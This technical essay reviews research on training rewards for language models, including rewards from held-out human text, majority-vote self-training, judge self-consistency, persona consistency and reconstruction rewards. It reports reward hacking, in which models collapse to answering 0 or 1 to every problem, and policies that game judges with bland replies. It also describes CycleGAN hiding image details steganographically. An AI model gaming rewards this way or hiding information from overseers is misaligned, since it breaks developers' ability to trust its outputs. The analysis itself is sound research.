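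Even when people wrote the original text, a model may rewrite it before training. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) trains models to predict the ideas in future papers. Since papers don't present their ideas in a standard form, GPT-5.4 extracts the target idea from each paper's title and abstract, and a second call checks that the abstract supports it. The facts in the target come from the researchers, but GPT-5.4 chooses what matters and how to word it.

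A reward based on another model's text is still tied to text the policy did not write, but it teaches the policy the other model's habits. Suppose 5% of human replies and 60% of AI-written replies end by asking what the other person thinks. If 30% of the corpus is AI-written, the best forecast gives this ending a probability of 21.5%, more than four times the human rate. Training a model on this corpus to avoid the habits a lenient judge rewards would teach it some of those same habits.

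### One continuation out of many

Even a fresh, human-written text is only one of many that could have followed the same context. One of Ranard's published examples hides the end of a calculation. GPT-5.5's final expression is algebraically equal to the real one, but it groups two terms inside a bracket where the paper writes them separately. The forecast scored −0.279, below the −0.245 for copied context. A reward based on this comparison would therefore have penalized a correct derivation, although such errors average out over many examples.

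The problem depends on the length of the target. When the target is a single token, a policy can reason correctly and still lose reward because the author chose another symbol, while a target of several paragraphs has a huge number of reasonable alternatives. Ranard chose equation endings as a compromise and tested longer text separately, using 661 passages from 40 papers. The table shows the forecasts' advantage per token over copied context, as scored by Qwen.

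| Part of the real text scored | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| First 100 tokens | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| First 200 tokens | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| First 400 tokens | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

Most of the gain from GPT-5.5's forecasts comes in the first 200 tokens, though they still help a little after that. With high reasoning, its total gain (the average per token times the number of tokens) is about 1.8 over the first 50 tokens and 4.4 over all 400, with only about 0.6 coming from the last 200. GPT-5.4 nano's total gain falls from about 0.8 over the first 200 tokens to 0.4 over all 400, so its forecasts seem to do slightly worse than copied context on the later text, although a difference this small could be chance. Scoring the later text adds a lot of noise and little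 signal, which is another reason to expect a policy's thoughts to be more useful for predicting short replies than long documents.

To reduce noise, designers could score only the opening of a long continuation. The policy would then get no credit for anticipating where the text ends up, which may matter most for story planning or long conversations. Where many people have replied to the same post, scoring a thought against all the replies would reduce the noise without shortening the target.

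### The limits of imitation

Even if the reference text is new, human-written and plentiful, and the scorer has no flaws to exploit, the model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. If 70% of the replies to a question about nosebleeds recommend tilting the head back, which is bad advice, the average log-probability reward is highest when the model gives that advice a probability of 70%.

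People also have habits that suit them but not an assistant. They reply when they are tired, change the subject to themselves, or agree just to end a conversation. In the speech experiment by Ohashi and colleagues, one model scored lower on safety tasks after training on friendly telephone conversations. The best model in the dialogue experiment already won about half of its comparisons with human replies, so imitating people better could hardly have raised its win rate.

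A model that predicts people well doesn't have to talk like them. If it predicts that someone will misunderstand an explanation, it could write a clearer one. But something other than the prediction has to define which reply is better, and a score for that is again a proxy reward.

A reward can fail to teach the right behaviour even when the reference text shows it. *NOVER* includes a test with questions about what a participant in a group conversation thinks. Some questions have no answer because the participant was absent when the topic came up. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 29.7% correctly after SFT on the reference answers but only 23.4% after NOVER training, compared with 19.3% when it was only prompted to reason. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already tries, and the model rarely tried to reject a question.

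The case for these rewards is stronger when predicting the text requires knowledge or reasoning. To predict the next line of a derivation, a model may have to derive it. In one of Ranard's examples, a paper lists the first members of a family of polynomials. GPT-5.5 worked out the next member, while GPT-5.4 nano repeated the previous one. Across all the equations, GPT-5.5's lift under Qwen rose from 0.166 without reasoning to 0.201 at the highest reasoning setting, using about 4,800 reasoning tokens per forecast. Ranard cautions that some of this gain may come from better imitation of how physicists write. Reasoning made almost no difference on the longer passages.

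Predicting text written later can require even more of a model, because that text records what happened after the context ended. Nobody knew an experiment's result when it was planned, so a model cannot predict the published result by imitating what people believed at the time. Forecasting what researchers will study next is a less clear case, since their choices depend partly on fashion. Casual conversation provides less of this kind of evidence, because what a friend says next depends heavily on mood and taste.

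Rewarding a policy for predicting expert text can also fail once the policy knows more than the expert. For example, if a doctor's first note names the wrong illness, the reward favours predicting that mistake. The reward would favour the correct diagnosis if the target were instead a note from a month later, when the test results are in.

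## Self-consistency as a reward, and when it is tied to outside text

Good held-out text is limited, and for some questions nobody has written down a right answer. Rewards for self-consistency seem to avoid both problems, but researchers use the term for three practices. Majority-vote training rewards a policy for giving the answer that most of its own samples give. Judge self-training rewards a judge for reaching the same verdict whenever it compares the same two replies. A consistency check against outside text compares the output with something the policy did not write, such as a persona description, a source document or the human side of a conversation. Only this third practice is an anchored reward, because in the other two the model in training produces both the target and the output.

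### A vote among the model's own answers

For each question, the policy writes a group of solutions, and a program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each. The reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer in the group} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies this reward to the questions the model will be tested on. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward on ordinary training sets and calls the method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). The vote gives some information about correctness, because correct solutions lead to the same answer while mistakes often lead to many different ones.

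Sometimes many samples contain the same mistake. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the policy answers 17 in 45% of its samples, 12 in 40%, and various other numbers in the rest. If the group is large enough, 17 wins the vote, so every sample that says 17 gets a reward of 1 and every other sample gets 0. The table assumes that each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5.

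| Rounds of training | 17 (wrong) | 12 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 55.1% | 32.7% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The wrong answer approaches 100% because each win makes the next one more likely. The average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.98, so the run looks like a success to anyone who watches only the reward. With a group of 32, the right answer would win about 38% of the first votes by chance, and early wins could put it ahead permanently.

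If 12 starts at 45% and 17 at 40%, the same arithmetic raises the right answer to 98%, which is why the method can help at first. If the right answer leads by 45% to 40% on 60 of 100 questions and trails by the same margin on the other 40, a single sample is right 43% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards. But a vote among the original model's samples would already have answered those 60 questions correctly. On this account, training only teaches the policy to give in one sample the answer that used to take a vote. To do better than the vote, the policy has to learn something on one question that helps it with another.

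The model gets worse at the other 40 questions. Before training, 32 samples would almost certainly include a right answer to any of the 100 questions. After ten rounds, 32 samples would include a right answer for only about 75, and further training would push this number towards 60. This loss matters if a person or program will choose among the samples.

### From early gains to one answer for everything

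Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of competition problems, with 32 samples per question, and tested it on three other sets. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each training collection. With two of the collections, it matched reinforcement learning with true answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it matched reinforcement learning with true answers at first, but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers finally reached.

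The policy's accuracy then collapsed, while its reward and its divergence from the original model jumped. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. Training on the easier MATH collection also collapsed when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

The example with 17 and 12 cannot explain this ending, because its winning answer was already popular for that question. In a real model, all questions share the same parameters. A policy that gives the same answer, such as 1, to every question gets full agreement on all of them, and it is easier to learn than thousands of separate answers. If the reward were based on true answers, this policy would earn it only on the few problems whose answer is 1.

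The KL penalty in this experiment had a coefficient of 0.001, which is too small to matter. With that coefficient, the odds of a habit that raises the reward by 0.01 can increase by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was earning the full reward by giving 0 as its final answer, which the paper says it did regardless of the problem. The paper prints two of these responses. In one, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution of a given strength required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The model could evidently still solve these problems,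 but it didn't need the solutions to earn the reward.

Majority voting gave lasting improvement only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. When Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, its reward rose but its test results got worse.

Test-time training on a small set ends differently. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, and it settled on one answer per problem. It then stopped learning, because a group of identical answers gives no training signal, but its accuracy stayed high.

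Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared self-consistency training (TTRL) with training on the true answers. On the same 30 problems, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.5% to 22.1%, and training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%. The higher figure is an upper bound, since that model trained on the answers to its own test. Agreement among the samples rose much faster under TTRL than under training on the true answers. Accuracy under TTRL levelled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit.

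### When exploration prevents collapse

An obvious remedy is to reward variety, which researchers call exploration. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) work out how strong this reward must be. They analyse a single question with $n$ possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength $c$ pulls the policy towards giving all answers equally often.

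The paper proves that there are two boundaries for $c$. If $c$ is below $1/n$, the policy almost always commits to whichever answer was most common at the start. If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, it ends up giving every answer equally often. Between the two, the outcome depends on the starting point. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration never changes the order of the answers if it treats them all alike. In the earlier example, it could keep 12 among the samples but could not move it ahead of 17. Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes the answers in some other way, such as a program that checks them.

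A common form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers, equal to $-c\log(\text{share})$, where the share is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. Suppose that all but one of $G$ samples agree. Each sample in the majority earns $1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}$, and the odd one out earns $c\log G$. The odd one out does better if

$$c\,\log(G-1) > 1,$$

which for groups of eight means that $c$ must exceed 0.51.

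This holds only if the bonus is part of the reward that GRPO normalizes. When nearly all samples agree, the standard deviation of the majority reward is small (0.33 in a group of eight where one sample differs), so dividing by it roughly triples the advantage of agreeing. A bonus added after the division is not scaled up this way, so it must be about two to three times as large to prevent collapse.

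Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 competition problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer on 66% to 79% of the problems where no answer had dominated at the start, depending on the run. The figure was below 2% when the bonus was included in the reward with $c = 0.6$, and 62% to 77% when the same bonus was added after the division.

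The table shows what the bonus did for accuracy. In the last column, a separate reward model picked one solution out of 32.

| Training | One sample is right | At least one of 32 is right | The chosen one of 32 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept correct answers among the samples but removed nearly all of the gain in single-sample accuracy. The untrained model did best when a reward model chose among its solutions, so majority-vote training made results on these problems worse for a developer who has a reward model. The problems were an unusually hard test because the majority answer was wrong on half of them.

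The theory also covers only one question at a time. In another experiment, a model answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and it settled on the same letter for most of them. For some questions, the leading letter later changed, which the theory rules out for a question that shares no parameters with others.

### Which remedies add outside information

Much of the trouble comes from labels that change with the policy. Shafayat and colleagues therefore had the original model vote once on every question and used the results as fixed labels. Answering 1 to every question then earns a reward only where the original vote was 1. Training became stable, and the model did about as well as with SRT. The fixed labels contain no outside information, so training still rewards 17 on any question where the original model preferred it.

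Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried two less rigid ways to separate the labels from the policy. In the first, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. In the second, the votes come from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the policy. At each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the current policy's, with the policy's weight falling from 1% to 0.01% over training. The table gives accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems after training Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 problems from DAPO.

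| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no training) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Vote on rephrased questions | 78.4% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Both | 81.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 17.7% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight the 94% on GSM8K, which beats training with true answers. They suggest that GSM8K's school-level word problems are easy enough for a model to master without labels. However, the untrained model solved 72% of competition problems and only 28% of these easier ones, so it was probably giving many answers in a form that the scoring program missed. Any reward that fixed this would have raised the score. On the three harder sets, training with true answers beat the best unlabelled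 method by 5 to 7 points. That lead shrank to about 2 points or less after training on the easier MATH collection.

The version with rephrased questions stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Rephrasing exposes mistakes that depend on how a question is worded, but not a misconception that persists across wordings. A policy that answers 0 to everything also goes undetected, because its answers to both versions match. The new wording comes from another model, but it adds no information about the right answer.

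The slow teacher remained stable on both collections, but it still learns from the policy. At the initial rate, the policy's recent parameters would make up half of the teacher after 69 steps, so if the policy drifted for long enough, the teacher could drift too. Freezing the teacher removes this risk but lowers accuracy somewhat. A frozen teacher reached 78.0% on MATH500 and 88.4% on GSM8K.

Choosing easier questions works for a different reason. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO questions on which the original model's sampled answers agreed most. SRT did not collapse in three passes over these questions, and the model did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Selecting questions this way requires no labels. However, the average reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training could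 still end in collapse.

Early stopping adds a little outside information. Using true answers for 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, Shafayat and colleagues could see when accuracy peaked and keep the checkpoint from that step. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step. The policy never trains on these answers, so it can't exploit them, but this also means they don't correct wrong votes.

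That requires including some true answers in the training itself. An experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests how many might be needed. They started with true answers to 2,048 questions and replaced a share of them with the model's most common wrong answer, which is what a mistaken majority vote would supply. With 30% of the labels replaced, most models still did nearly as well as with all the true answers. The Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, whereas Llama got worse at 50% and above. The wrong labels stayed fixed throughout. Together with the results from the original model's votes, this suggests that a moderate number of fixed wrong labels does less damage than labels that change with the policy. Rahman and colleagues did not test a mixture of true answers and live votes.

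They did find that outside information can help before reinforcement learning starts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 worked solutions that included the reasoning and ended in the right answer. Majority-vote training then improved the model. When the worked solutions left out the reasoning, majority-vote training failed, even though the model had first been trained on the same mathematical text.

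### Judges that agree with themselves

Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare, which conversation seldom provides. A program can easily compare a judge's repeated verdicts on the same pair of replies, so a developer could take a majority vote over those verdicts and then use the judge to train a conversational model.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train a judge this way. The judge reads a question and two replies, writes a critique and gives a verdict $y$, which is −1 if it prefers the first reply and 1 if it prefers the second. It does this eight times for each pair. The training label combines these verdicts with the labels from earlier rounds:

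$$\hat y = \text{sign}\big(\text{average of the current verdicts} + \text{average of the earlier labels}\big)$$

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first reply, so the verdicts average −0.25, and the earlier labels were 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.33. The two averages add up to a positive number, so the label is 1. The three verdicts for the second reply each get a reward of 1, and the other five each get −1. If the sum is exactly zero, no verdict gets a reward. Among the verdicts that match the label, those whose critiques are most similar in meaning to the rest get an extra 0.1.

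On five benchmarks for judges, this training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 70.9 to 73.5. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5, and a plain majority vote reached 71.7. The earlier labels mattered most, since without them the average fell to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's score.

The judge also became less sensitive to the order of the replies. On RewardBench, one of the five, the untrained Qwen3-4B reached the right verdict in both orders 69.7% of the time. Training with human labels raised this to 71.4%, and ConsistRM to 74.2%.

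Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to select the training data, removing every pair that the judge got right in all eight attempts. This probably didn't give the method an unfair advantage, because the filter kept the pairs that the judge got wrong every time, and the judge's own votes would mislead it on those pairs.

Checking a judge's verdicts against each other cannot reveal a consistent bias. A judge that always prefers the longer reply will give the same verdict however often it is asked and whichever reply comes first. The benchmark results show that ConsistRM's judge did not end up like this, but the reward would not have prevented it. Liang and colleagues also tried basing the extra reward for critiques on the judge's confidence in its own tokens, computed from their probabilities, rather than on similarity in meaning.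 This lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's average on two benchmarks from 68.2 to 65.4, which they attribute to reward hacking.

The bonus for similar critiques also suggests that rewarding a chatbot's replies for resembling one another would make them less varied. If a user asks about a lost cat, most sampled replies will express sympathy, and a few will mention the neighbour's shed or the speaker's own pet. Plain sympathy is closest to all the other replies, so training would make it even more common. Rewarding the log-probability the model gives to replies written by people would instead favour each kind of reply in proportion to how often people give it.

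### Consistency with text the policy did not write

A persona description can serve as reference text. Suppose a policy plays a retired nurse who hates flying, and someone asks whether she is coming to the wedding in Spain. A judge that reads the description can reject "Yes, I've booked my flight, can't wait!" The policy cannot change this verdict by giving the same answer consistently, because the description stays the same whatever the policy writes.

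Unlike a held-out continuation, the reference text is visible to the policy, so the policy can avoid saying anything the text could contradict. "How lovely, I do enjoy a wedding!" contradicts nothing in the description, or in almost any other description. Such a reply is also safer if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of accurate details, a reply with three of them passes 86% of the time, and a reply with none always passes. Training would remove the details that made the persona worth having. Arora and colleagues saw a similar drift towards safe, generic replies when they trained a spoken dialogue model for coherence.

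In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai and colleagues trained models to play a patient, a student and a social chat partner. They measured whether each line fitted the persona description, whether the lines fitted one another, and whether the model's answers to questions about the persona stayed the same. They checked these measures against human annotations, and using them as rewards reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Only the first measure is tied to text the model did not write, because the other two compare the model's own outputs with one another. The questions about the persona do make evasion harder, since a bland answer to "Do you mind flying?" is clearly a failure.

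Another way to penalize blandness is to score each reply with the real description and with descriptions of other people, then reward the difference. The remark about enjoying weddings passes every time with either, so it gets no reward. "I'm looking at trains, you know what I'm like with planes" might pass every time with the real description and 60% of the time with others, for a reward of 0.4. The score with other people's descriptions differs from reply to reply, unlike the baseline in likelihood lift, so GRPO does not cancel it. The policy could still game this reward by reciting the description in an unnatural reply such as "As a retired nurse with two sons who hates flying, I'll take the train", which would score even higher.

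A check against the human side of a conversation has the same weakness. A loose judge would give an all-purpose reply nearly the same score whatever the person had said, so the person's words would barely affect the reward. A live conversation adds another weakness, because the policy influences what the person says next. If it keeps to small talk, the person will say little that it could contradict. Recorded human turns prevent this, though they may not fit what the policy has just said.

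### Rebuilding the source from the output

A summary that repeats a document's opening sentence is consistent with the document, but it leaves out nearly everything. Reconstruction rewards address this by asking how well a second model can recover the source $x$ from the policy's output $z$:

$$r(z) = \log q(x \mid z)$$

Bland output gets a low reward here because it contains little information about the source. The formula looks like the log-probability reward for a held-out continuation, which the policy has to predict without seeing it. Here the policy has read $x$, so it can get the highest reward by copying it.

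In translation, a model can't simply copy its input. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (He, Xia et al., 2016) trained one model to translate a sentence and another to translate it back. The reward combined the probability of recovering the original sentence with a language model's score for the fluency of the translation. Starting with only 10% of the available translated sentence pairs, the method translated French to English about as accurately as ordinary training on all of them. Those initial pairs are important because translating a sentence and back doesn't by itself establish what words mean. If one model translates "yesterday" as the French word for "tomorrow" and the other reverses the error, they still recover every sentence perfectly, and the French is still fluent.

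The usual defence against copying in summaries is a length limit, but a short text of apparent gibberish could in principle encode the whole source. Real replies in the dialogue experiment had about 2.5 bits per token under the SFT model. At that rate, a 300-token source contains about 750 bits and a normal 50-token summary about 125. A model that can choose freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can encode up to 15.6 bits in each token, or 780 bits in 50 tokens, which is more than the source contains.

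Image models have learned to do something like this. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a system in which one model turned aerial photographs into maps and a second turned the maps back into photographs. The recovered photographs showed details, such as dots on a white roof, where the map appeared plain grey. The first model had hidden these details in the map as a pattern that people could hardly see, and the second had learned to read it.

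The two models could develop this code because they trained together. A frozen reader cannot learn a private code, but a policy can still find strings of keywords that help the reader more than clear sentences would. One test is to have a separate model paraphrase the output before the reader sees it. The paraphrase should keep most of the information in a summary's meaning and remove information hidden in odd word choices.
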